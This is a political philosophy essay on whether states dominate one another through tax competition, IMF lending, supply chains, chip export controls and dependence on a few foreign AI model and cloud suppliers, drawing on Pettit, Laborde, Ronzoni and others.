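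Some of this reasoning seems too quick. Each gunslinger has good reason to be extremely polite to the other and to feel fear when he looks him in the eye. So both seem to fail Pettit's eyeball test, and it is little comfort to either that the other fails it too. But neither has reason to feel inferior. Schmidt's verdict is plausible if domination is mainly about whose choices are secure, and MacRae's is plausible if it is mainly about status.

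Two nuclear powers of equal strength may resemble the gunslingers, except that each can usually retaliate after a surprise attack. If both keep missiles on submarines, for example, enough would survive for the victim to destroy the attacker. Pettit counts a penalty like this as an external check, so neither government can attack the other at will, and each has much less uncontrolled power than the size of its arsenal suggests. Even someone who accepts Schmidt's argument could deny that they dominate each other to any great extent.

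The comparison would fit if whoever fired first could destroy all the other side's missiles. Each government would then hold the other's population at its mercy. On Schmidt's view this would be mutual domination, while on MacRae's it would be a terrible danger to both equally. Gädeke's theory also gives no reason to think that anarchy dominates either side, since anarchy favours neither. A non-nuclear country between the two has a further complaint, because a war would destroy it and it cannot deter either side.

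### A great power next door

On almost any theory, a great power dominates a small neighbour if it could occupy that country within a week with little to fear from anyone else. The relationship also fails Pettit's straight-talk test, because the small country's diplomats will choose their words carefully. The theories differ over what anarchy, the lack of a higher authority, contributes. Pettit can say that anarchy allows the great power to dominate, but that only the great power dominates.

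Gädeke thinks a state of nature gives the strong systematic power over the weak, which suggests that the missing institutions are part of the domination. Similarly, she thinks the lack of a capacity to regulate the world economy leads to large-scale domination of both states and individuals.

If the great power collapsed, its small neighbour would, on Pettit's view, be free of domination at least until another dominator appeared. On Gädeke's view, it might resemble the woman who avoids every man in a sexist society, because its safety would still depend on which nearby states happened to be strong. The comparison is imperfect because the woman learns every day that her voice counts for less, whereas other states may treat a remote island that nobody wants to invade with perfect courtesy. The island's main complaint is that it would have nobody to turn to for help if that changed.

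The kind of power a great power has over a small country therefore depends heavily on how other states behave. If they would impose sanctions and send weapons as soon as it invaded, its power would be closer to what Gädeke calls opportunistic, like that of a mugger whom the police are likely to catch. If they instead regard the small country as part of its sphere of influence, they are peripheral agents who uphold its power. Anarchy, the absence of a world government, can thus be much worse for small states in one period than in another.

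International institutions do not automatically prevent domination. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto, so any of them can block a resolution against its own invasion of a neighbour. Pettit recognises that strong states may have undue influence over international bodies, and he also advises weaker states to combine with one another. A small country could instead ask a rival great power for protection, but that power might then dominate it.

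A world government would end anarchy, but it could also dominate everyone. Pettit leaves open whether republicans should prefer it in principle. He sets it aside because a state that gave up power alone would invite another to take over its territory, and he thinks it highly unlikely that all states would give up power together.

### Rigstad's objection

The philosopher Mark Rigstad argued in 2011 that Pettit's law of peoples deals poorly with the structural sources of domination across borders. He thinks Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and relies too much on self-sufficient states to keep their citizens free. He also objects that Pettit looks for identifiable agents who impose domination on purpose or through negligence.

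Tax competition shows why this might matter. Suppose twenty poor countries each cut their corporate tax rate from 30 to 15 per cent to attract factories. Since they all do it, none gains an advantage over the others, and each collects half as much tax on the same profits. Any of them could restore the old rate, but its government expects the factories would then go to the other nineteen. No firm has threatened anyone, yet the citizens of all twenty countries have lost much of their control over what their governments can afford.

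Pettit has a good answer to the first two complaints, at least in his 2016 essay. He argues that peoples have sovereign liberties only under a shared international order, and he wants states to cooperate on public health, sustainable development and trade. He also expects multinational corporations to exploit states' desire for investment by encouraging them to undercut one another on tax, and he wants states to guard against this together.

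The complaint about identifiable agents is partly unfair, since on Pettit's theory a firm can dominate a country without doing anything to it. He adds in a footnote that reformers will often have to deal first with the structures that make domination easier. So he can recommend a common minimum tax without first finding a culprit. But he says that a political ideal is only a wish list unless it addresses someone who can act on it, and he thinks states are the main actors in world politics.

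Rigstad still has a point about structures that constrain states without giving any particular agent power over them. If the factories belong to thousands of firms, each too small to pressure a government, Pettit can't name a dominator, and his footnote covers only structures that assist dominators. He could still ask states to prevent the damage for the sake of a fair commercial order. But the twenty countries would then be asking for help with a shared problem, whereas on a structural view they could complain that the order itself dominates them. The difference would matter most if richer countries profited from the low taxes and saw no reason to help.

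## Laborde and Ronzoni on states in a global economy

The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni share Pettit's concern for free states, but they start from the world economy, where Rigstad's structures without an obvious dominator are easiest to find. They think globalisation threatens the freedom of states. It is less clear whether they mean the global economy itself dominates states or makes it easier for others to dominate them.

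### Resources, institutions and poverty

Republicans have traditionally thought of justice as something citizens owe one another within a republic, so they seem to have little to say about world poverty. Laborde's *Republicanism and Global Justice*, which appeared in 2010 and again in a 2013 collection, sketches a remedy. She distinguishes agent-relative domination, in which the dominator's power rests on its own resources, such as its wealth or its army, from systemic domination, in which that power rests on institutions.

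A country with a large market can have power over a small neighbour because it could ruin that neighbour by refusing to buy its fruit. The way the World Trade Organization enforces its rulings can add to this power. A country that wins a trade case can, as a last resort, raise its tariffs against the loser. A large economy can do serious damage this way, but a small one would mostly raise prices for its own people. The large country therefore has little to fear if it breaks the rules at the small one's expense.

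Laborde describes structurally enabled domination, which Pettit also accepts. It has dominators, such as the large economy in this example, whereas what Gädeke calls systemic domination does not.

Laborde's own language sometimes suggests a bolder view. Enroth (2012), in *On the Uses of Republican Liberty in Global Political Theory*, notes that she extends the word "domination" to systemic power structures and describes people as vulnerable to distant, anonymous decisions. But when she assigns responsibility, she names rich Western states, multinational corporations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Enroth suspects that republicans gain rhetorically from using both descriptions, because a dominating world order sounds more menacing than a few bad actors, while a list of culprits gives people someone to accuse.

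This is a fair warning, but one can consistently say that institutions give certain agents their power and that those agents then dominate. The charge would apply to Laborde only if she blamed the order itself in cases where she could not name anyone who held power through it.

She also introduces "capability-denying domination". Philosophers use "capability" for what a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. The phrase connects two complaints, that people lack basic capabilities and that others have power over them, and each problem can make the other worse. For example, a poor coastal country that cannot afford good trade lawyers might sign a bad fishing agreement with a rich one. It would then lose much of its catch, have less money for schools and lawyers, and be in a weaker position when the agreement comes up for renewal.

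Aid alone would not solve this problem, since a rich country could feed a poor one for decades and still stop whenever it liked. Laborde therefore wants both to lift people out of absolute poverty and to reduce large inequalities that give some states power over others. She objects to inequalities between countries only when they support this kind of domination.

Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, thinks most republicans, including Laborde and Pettit, ask too little here. He argues that they have not fully understood how poverty and economic inequality lead to domination, and that they should treat reducing both as equally urgent at home and abroad. He has a point about inequality. A country whose people all have enough to eat may still be unable to refuse a much richer neighbour's terms, because it would lose far more than the neighbour if they stopped trading. If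 we checked only whether people lack basic capabilities, we could overlook this.

### Elections that decide too little

In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Ronzoni (2016) argue that globalisation unleashes forms of unchecked power that give other states and non-state bodies new opportunities to dominate a state. Like Pettit, they hold that citizens of a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination. They therefore think republicanism can explain the connection between domestic and international injustice better than rival theories can.

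Suppose a government cuts nurses' pay because a foreign lender insists. Someone who compares incomes across the world will notice that the nurses are poorer, and someone who thinks rich countries owe poor ones help may ask whether the government receives enough aid. A republican will also ask who could have stopped the government from paying the nurses more.

The word "opportunities" raises the same doubt as Young's word "threat". An opportunity to dominate must belong to some agent, and Laborde and Ronzoni have in mind states and other powerful bodies. On this reading, globalisation makes domination easier but does not itself dominate anyone.

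In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, which appeared online in January 2026, Ronzoni (2024) calls such a state a "post-democracy", a term she borrows from the political scientist Colin Crouch. The state holds regular elections and is formally independent, but its most important decisions escape democratic scrutiny. Its government is under pressure to look responsible to investors, and it puts this ahead of representing its citizens. Voters may remove one party because of its budget and get much the same budget from the next.

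Ronzoni concludes that the world needs stronger states protected by international rules, not a world government. But she concedes in a footnote that outside pressure is only part of the problem, since many people have never trusted their state to protect them from anything. If a government has always let factory owners do as they please, foreign investors did not take protection away from the workers, although they may make it harder to introduce.

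### The Fund, the brands and the investors

The IMF lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their policies. Ronzoni considers this a straightforward case of domination when the conditions are prohibitive. The dominator is easy to identify because the Fund has a board and a staff and can carry out a plan. Governments that turn to the Fund have often run out of other lenders, so they depend heavily on its decision.

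The Fund's power is more arbitrary if it can demand new labour laws from one borrower and not from another than if published rules limit it to asking for what it needs to get its money back. Borrowing countries are members of the Fund too, but votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. The United States has enough votes to block the most important decisions, such as changes to the voting shares. This gives it a lot of influence, but to show that it dominates a borrower through the Fund, one would have to show that it can decide the terms of a loan, not just block reforms of the Fund.

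In her second case, the supply chain, Ronzoni adds to Young's account of the garment industry. In her view, workers in poor countries often suffer bad conditions because a corporation has power over their government. It can press the government to keep labour standards low or to ignore factories that break the law. It can also threaten to leave countries that protect workers better, and those countries may then weaken their laws to keep the jobs.

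Whether anyone dominates a country in this way depends on how many firms buy its exports. If one brand buys 40 per cent of its clothing exports, the labour minister has good reason to ask what that brand thinks before she raises the minimum wage. If a hundred brands buy 1 per cent each, none of them could do the country much harm by leaving on its own. The minister may be just as reluctant to raise wages, but on the agential view the brands don't dominate her government unless they can act together.

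Some power across borders reaches people without going through their governments. Linger (2017), in *Resisting the Global Leviathan*, gives the example of a state that closes its borders to everyone with blue eyes. Such a state would control people in many countries without interfering with any of their governments. He calls this individualised transnational domination. A brand that drops a factory because its workers unionised may be a similar case, and a stronger state would not automatically protect those workers. Ronzoni's emphasis on states is therefore more helpful where a firm gets its way by weakening the law.

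Ronzoni also discusses how capital's ability to leave a country can influence its government. The owners often don't have to move their capital or even threaten to, because governments adjust their policies in advance. She thinks this fits republican theory very well, and it does resemble the case of the wife who flatters her husband.

But a government can anticipate what might happen without being dominated. Governments also store grain because the harvest might fail. On the agential view, a government that adjusts to what might happen is dominated only if somebody can decide whether it happens. A company that owns a country's only large mine can decide whether to close it. "Global investors" do not make decisions as a body, though an individual investor might be rich enough to matter on her own. Ronzoni admits that her sketch is a blunt oversimplification, and she oversimplifies most here,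 where she moves between corporations and capital in general.

### Injustice without a dominator

In earlier work, Ronzoni (2009) described a wrong that does not require a dominator. *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice* starts from Rawls's idea of background justice. A long series of bargains, each fair on its own, can gradually leave some people so much stronger than others that later bargains are no longer fair. Rawls thought a society therefore needs institutions, such as inheritance taxes, to keep correcting the conditions under which people deal with one another.

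Rawls and his followers usually denied that the same principles apply across borders, because the world has no comparable set of institutions. Ronzoni objects that philosophers should first ask whether countries and people now deal with one another under conditions that make such institutions necessary. If two families quarrel over a well in a village without a court, one may still have wronged the other, and the lack of a court may be a reason to set one up. Lovett is persuaded that people can have a duty to create the missing institutions, though he rejects the view that citizens owe more to one another than to foreigners.

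Ronzoni's three possible examples are tax competition, escalating tariffs and company relocations. In trade policy, an escalating tariff usually means one that rises with each stage of processing. For instance, a rich country might charge nothing on cocoa beans and 20 per cent on chocolate. The cocoa growers can export their beans duty-free but would gain little from building a chocolate factory, so they remain poor and have little to bargain with when the tariff is negotiated.

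Background injustice gives a state grounds for complaint even if the state cannot point to anyone who holds power over it. The state can say that the terms on which states deal with one another are unfair and that states need common rules to make them fair. Gädeke goes further and says that the absence of a rule can be part of domination if it regularly favours one side. Ronzoni's 2009 argument does not need that claim, so a defender of the agential view can accept her argument without changing what he means by domination.

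### Two states and a tax base that can move

Tax competition shows why the difference between these ideas matters. Suppose firms in each of two states, Northland and Southland, make taxable profits of 100 a year, which is the state's tax base. Firms that cannot move, such as hotels and quarries, earn 20 of this, and firms that will go wherever taxes are lower earn the other 80. Both states tax profits at 30 per cent, so each raises 30.

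If Northland cuts its rate to 20 per cent and Southland doesn't, Northland attracts the 80 that can move. It then taxes 180 at 20 per cent and raises 36, while Southland taxes its remaining 20 at 30 per cent and raises 6. If both cut their rates, no firm has a reason to move, and each state raises 20.

| | Southland taxes at 30% | Southland taxes at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Northland taxes at 30% | Each raises 30 | Northland raises 6, Southland 36 |
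| Northland taxes at 20% | Northland raises 36, Southland 6 | Each raises 20 |

Northland's finance minister should cut her tax rate whatever Southland does. If Southland keeps its rate at 30 per cent, she raises 36 by cutting and 30 by not cutting. If Southland cuts, she raises 20 by cutting and only 6 by not cutting. Southland's minister can reason in the same way, so they end up with 20 each, although both would have preferred 30 each. Neither has attracted any firms, and the firms keep the 20 that the two governments have lost between them.

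Dagan (2022), in *Globalization and the transformation of tax sovereignty*, describes the real world as a market in which about 200 sovereign states compete for investment and residents, largely by offering attractive tax rates. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Catching Capital*, the philosopher Peter Dietsch thinks the main problem with this competition is its effect on self-determination. Voters in Northland and Southland may all want a 30 per cent tax and the hospitals it would pay for, but neither electorate can get them just by voting at home.

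The example exaggerates how easily firms move, since real firms also care about roads, courts and skilled workers. But a firm can move its profits without moving its factories. It can transfer its brand name to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay large fees to use the name, so that the profits appear where the tax is low. Economists call this profit shifting. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimates that multinationals moved 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

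The example has an identifiable agent even apart from the investors, because Southland's government can reduce Northland's revenue from 30 to 6 whenever it likes. Northland can do the same to Southland, so the two states are a little like Schmidt's gunslingers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Northland can respond by cutting its own tax rate. Southland would then raise only 20, so it has less to gain from cutting first.

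Retaliation works less well against a small tax haven. Suppose a haven with a base of only 10 also taxes at 30 per cent and raises 3. If it cuts its rate to 10 per cent and attracts 80 from Northland, it raises 9. It gains 6, and Northland loses 24. Northland could win the firms back by matching the haven's rate, but then it would raise only 10. This illustrates Ronzoni's claim that some countries turn tax competition into a weapon against others.

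Pettit accepts that states can now harm one another through policies that would once have been harmless. Enroth complains that Pettit leaves states to settle by debate which of these policies limit other states' freedom. Debate might not be enough, since a tax haven, for example, has good reason to keep arguing.

### A thousand investors or one

How much tax Northland loses when an investor leaves depends on who owns the 80 that can move. If a thousand investors own 0.08 each and one leaves, Northland loses 0.024 in tax. This is less than a thousandth of its revenue, probably too little for the finance minister to notice. If a single investor owns all 80 and leaves, Northland loses 24 of its 30 in revenue.

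Northland may end up with the same tax rate in both cases, but the single investor can also demand things unrelated to tax. She could offer to accept a 30 per cent rate if the government drops a new labour law or the prosecution of her brother. Even after Northland cuts its rate, she could leave because a newspaper there annoyed her. The thousand investors can't bargain this way. They go where taxes are lower, so Northland can predict what they will do without finding out what any of them wants.

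On Pettit and Lovett's view, the single investor dominates Northland if she knows about her power and nothing but her own will keeps her from using it. Shoppers can also take their business elsewhere, but one shopper rarely matters to a shop, and Pettit already counts a corporation as dominating a town if it could wreck the town's economy by leaving. The thousand investors are a multitude, so they do not dominate Northland, however much revenue it loses. Ten investors who owned 8 each might be a latent team if they belonged to the same business association and each expected the others to leave if he did.

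Laborde could also say that the single investor dominates Northland. The investor's power would be agent-relative because she is rich, and systemic because treaties let her take her money abroad. If there were a thousand investors instead, Laborde would have to say either that they dominate Northland as a group or that no one does.

Vrousalis could say that they do. Unlike small investors who sell bonds in a panic, owners of mobile capital have a lasting interest in low taxes, and each of them, like the guards in his prison, can pursue that interest without relying on the others. But it is hard to say what a thousand investors choose together, unlike a guard, who chooses which prisoner to punish.

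Gädeke would look for a pattern that empowers some people while it disempowers others. There is no such pattern between Northland and Southland, which are in the same position. There may be one within each country, between people who can move their wealth abroad and people such as nurses and hotel keepers, who have to stay. If the government considers what investors expect before it considers what voters want, the nurses have less say in their own country, however many investors there are. This seems to be the best case for saying that tax competition dominates anyone even though there is no dominator. It applies more directly to citizens than to states, and it depends on showing that the nurses have lost standing as well as money.

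Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, allow that people can suffer structural oppression across borders through the overlapping and perhaps unintended effects of many agents' actions. They also say that domination consists in subjection to the will of another or others. This definition is easy to apply to a single investor but hard to apply to a thousand investors, none of whom may have any view about Northland.

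### Whether the states are doing it to themselves

A sceptic could reply that Northland and Southland simply have a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Two villages that overfish a shared lake have the same problem. Neither village dominates the other, and it would be odd to say that the lake dominates both. The villages need an agreement on how many fish to catch, just as the two states need one on tax.

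The objection is right that the table of revenues does not show that anyone dominates the two states. The numbers are the same whether the firms belong to one person or a thousand. They are also compatible with Ronzoni's claim that tax competition may be a background injustice, so the sceptic can agree that the states need common rules and still deny that anyone dominates them.

But a collective action problem does not rule out domination either. A thousand slaves might be able to overpower twenty overseers and never try, because nobody wants to be the first to attack. Their masters rely on this collective action problem to dominate them. Similarly, a lender may have power over each of ten desperate governments only because they have not managed to bargain together. Even if we know that the governments would do better by cooperating, we still don't know whether the lender dominates them.

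The comparison with the lake also leaves out that firms keep the money when the two states cut their taxes, whereas nobody gains when the villages catch too many fish and both eventually go hungry. This doesn't make the firms dominators, since people can profit from a contest without having any power over it, but it gives them a reason to oppose an agreement between the states. The sceptic's description is enough if mistrust is all that prevents an agreement, but not if some firm or government can block one at will, because the states then have a dominator as well as a collective action problem.

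### The 15 per cent minimum

States have tried to make such an agreement. In October 2021, in talks organised by the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, more than 130 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. Many of these governments, including most in the European Union, began to apply the rule in 2024.

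The rule is designed to work even if some states stay out. Suppose a firm pays only 5 per cent on its profits in a haven. The haven can collect the missing 10 per cent itself. If it doesn't, the firm's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the firm operates can. The firm then gains little by reporting its profits in the haven, and the haven gives up revenue if it keeps its rate low. As a result, the finance ministers don't have to trust one another as much.

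Still, 15 per cent is a low floor. If Northland and Southland kept undercutting each other in steps of five percentage points, they would stop at 10 per cent, where each raises 10. Another cut would attract the 80 that can move, but 5 per cent of 180 is only 9. With a floor of 15 per cent, each raises 15 instead of 10, but that is only half of what each raised at the start. Love argues in *Profit shifting and tax competition policy* that profit shifting and tax competition are a global injustice, and he judges the OECD reforms by the minimum conditions for background justice in taxation. By that standard the floor does some good, but voters who wanted a 30 per cent tax still cannot rely on getting one.

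The United States then weakened the agreement. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States, and complained that it gave foreign governments a claim on American income. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes on American firms the House considered unfair. In June the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from the rules that let one country collect tax that a firm has not paid in another. They cited existing American minimum taxes, and Congress dropped the tax increase on foreign investors. The wider group of governments adopted the exemption in January 2026. American firms still have to pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its borders.

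The sceptic's description does not fit this episode very well. Nobody had to dominate Northland and Southland for them to cut their taxes, but when real states tried to stop undercutting one another, a single government changed the terms by threatening them with a penalty. That looks like agential power, though it is less clear that it was domination. The European Union has a large market and could have retaliated, so it was hardly at Washington's mercy. The American complaint was also one that republicans should take seriously, since Americans have no vote in the governments that would have collected the tax. A small country outside the G7 was in a weaker position than either the European Union or the United States. It could join the decision of January 2026, but the United States and six other rich countries had already settled the main terms.

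## States that depend on a few AI suppliers

A small country that disliked the tax deal of January 2026 could still tax its own hotels and quarries, but it has less to fall back on when it needs artificial intelligence. A government that uses AI systems to read X-rays, check tax returns or look for flaws in its power grid's software usually buys them from abroad. These systems run on specialised chips, many of them in data centres that cloud companies rent out. The most capable systems, called frontier models, come from a handful of developers. The suppliers of chips, data centres and models can each stop supplying the country, and it is usually possible to identify them.

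### How a network acquires a master

Banks set up SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, in the 1970s only because they wanted a better way than telex to send one another payment messages. It became more useful as more banks joined, until a bank outside it could hardly do business abroad. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

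Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, use SWIFT and the internet to explain how states gain such power. In many global networks, a few hubs have far more connections than other members because newcomers gain most by connecting to members that already have many. A state can monitor what passes through a hub, or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"), if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it in these ways.

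Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others. Such an advantage need not amount to domination. The only vet on an island has a bargaining advantage over the farmers, but she can't impose whatever terms she likes if the law caps her fees and requires her to treat sick animals.

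The explanation is structural, but the power it explains belongs to a state. Pettit could therefore accept it as an account of structurally enabled domination, and Vrousalis would say that the network creates the power but does not hold it.

### Whose computers they are

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, examine how much AI computing a country has on its territory, and which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. They studied nine leading cloud providers, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the computing is concentrated in a few regions, that a handful of companies built it, and that almost all of it runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company. According to Oxford researchers' figures published in the *New York Times* in June 2025, only 32 countries had large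 AI data centres, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

A minister who opens a data centre may gain less control than she thinks. If an American company owns it, the US government can give that company orders. Both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data they store abroad. Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom have partnered to build a "sovereign" AI cloud, which puts a German company in charge of the service but still relies on Nvidia's chips.

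The study may somewhat overstate how dependent countries are. The other 30 per cent of the market probably includes many local firms, and some governments have their own supercomputers. But most of those firms and governments are likely to need Nvidia's chips too.

### Chips that need a licence

American law can apply to a chip even when no American sells it. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and the US foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has used such rules to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

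Those companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this, which BIS (2026) presents as a way to stop people from getting round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of the number in a large AI data centre.

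The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks too many of them go on to places like China. Qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt, so a supplier needs Washington's permission to sell chips to a Malaysian company but could sell the same chips to a qualifying American company in Malaysia by filing a report. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Chip designers based in Israel, a country friendly with Washington, can't qualify for "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

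Malaysia is highly vulnerable to domination on Lovett's three factors (dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness). Without American chips, its data centres would have to give up most of their business or buy Chinese chips, and in 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's best AI chips could itself break American export rules. Malaysia packages a large share of the world's chips, so it could retaliate, but it would cause much less harm than it suffered. China is in a stronger position. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and Washington soon agreed to a truce.

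It is harder to judge how arbitrary the power is. BIS has published its rule, suppliers can apply for licences, and anyone may comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule took effect on the day it was published. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and had supported a bill in Congress that would have extended its authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS relies on, also exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the ordinary judicial review of American agencies. A Malaysian company that objects to the rule can write to BIS but has no obvious way to compel it to change course.

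A defender of the rule could reply that a seller who declines to sell does not interfere with anyone. The United States does not owe Malaysia chips, and it has a serious reason to keep them from the Chinese military. Pettit counts removing an option as interference, but it is debatable whether buying another country's goods was ever Malaysia's option.

This reply works less well for chips that a Malaysian company has already bought, because the United States is then controlling what the company does with its own property in its own country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that these chips may need a new American authorisation if the owner starts using them for a restricted purpose. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future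 supplies.

The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. Malaysia may well want this information for its own purposes, but a government hoping to reassure Washington would also require these disclosures. If that was the motive, Malaysia's position would resemble that of the wife who keeps her husband in a good mood.

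### An email account in The Hague

The International Criminal Court used Microsoft for its email and office software. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who worked for the court, mainly over its case against Israeli leaders, and the administration applied them first to the prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. It is unclear from these statements who decided to close Khan's account.

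Republicans can say that the court had a problem without settling who closed the account. Washington had the power to make American companies drop any foreign official of the court it chose to sanction, and Khan's colleagues knew it. Exit was easy for Khan himself, since anyone can get a new email address in a few minutes. The court as a whole would have more trouble moving its files, software and staff. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The other two factors were less favourable to Khan. The court supplies nothing that Washington needs, and Khan could seek a remedy only from the American government or American courts.

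How much a country loses by leaving a supplier also depends on who chooses the date. Suppose a country runs its hospitals on a foreign cloud that costs $30 million a year. A local provider would charge $40 million a year, and moving would take two years and cost $50 million. If the country plans the move, it pays $50 million once and then an extra $10 million a year, which is manageable. If the supplier cuts the country off tomorrow, the hospitals may have no patient records for months. A country that can afford to leave may therefore still have much to fear from a sudden cut-off.

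Companies can also cut off parts of a state without orders from any government. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cited its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The reason was good, but Microsoft writes those terms and decides who has broken them. Gädeke's worry about the protector who frees political prisoners also applies here, since a company that can cut off an army could later cut off a health ministry. The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere within days, so it was probably much less dependent than most ministries would be.

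### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case of access to AI models being cut off occurred in June 2026. The American developer Anthropic released a frontier model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to a restricted group. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Lowyat.net's *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

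The government was apparently worried that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. This account comes from a company that wanted its product back in use, but its complaint about procedure does not depend on who was right about the risk. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", which is much the same as what Lovett would ask for.

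On 26 June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. The Commerce Secretary said the government had been working to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but this gave Britain no say in whether its hospitals and companies could keep using it.

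The American government did not aim the order at Britain or any other particular country. That matters to whether it behaved badly, but less to whether it dominated anyone, because a kind master still dominates his slave. The power was very unequal, and it was also quite arbitrary, since the department imposed the control by private letter. But foreign users could easily do without Fable 5, because it was three days old and both Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. So although the episode was alarming, on Lovett's theory the United States dominated these users only to a small extent.

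This would change if governments built such models into their public services and Washington restricted several at once. Washington had already begun to influence other releases. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at first only to partners that the administration had approved, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Competition among developers gives a foreign government less protection when they all answer to one government, as three American suppliers would.

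It is also hard to say when Washington acquired this power. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ghaffary and Eastland mention doubts about whether export controls can cover access to a model. If the law did not allow the order, one could argue that the government had no such power on 11 June. But Anthropic obeyed the order the same day, even though it thought the order was mistaken, and foreign governments now have to plan for the possibility of another. In November BIS formally abolished a general control on the export of model weights, the numerical values that make a model work. But that control had never been enforced, and the June order had come by letter to a single company.

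### Ways of leaving

In response to the suspension, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, as am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports. Poorer countries may find it more realistic to start with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough chips can run a copy of such a model, and nobody else can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers.

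Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This gap would hardly matter to a ministry that uses AI to translate letters, but it might matter to one that uses AI to protect the power grid, because attackers with the newer model could find flaws that the older one misses. How much a state loses by switching to open weights therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The state also depends on developers to keep publishing open weights. Many of the strongest open models have come from Chinese companies, so a state that leaves an American supplier may come to depend on a Chinese one for new versions.

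Some countries build national models. In 2025, Swiss universities released one called Apertus, along with its weights and training data. They had trained it on a Swiss supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips. If the United States stopped supplying chips, Switzerland could keep using Apertus on the machines it has, but would find it harder to train a much better successor. It would still be in a much better position than a country renting a model that someone else can turn off within hours.

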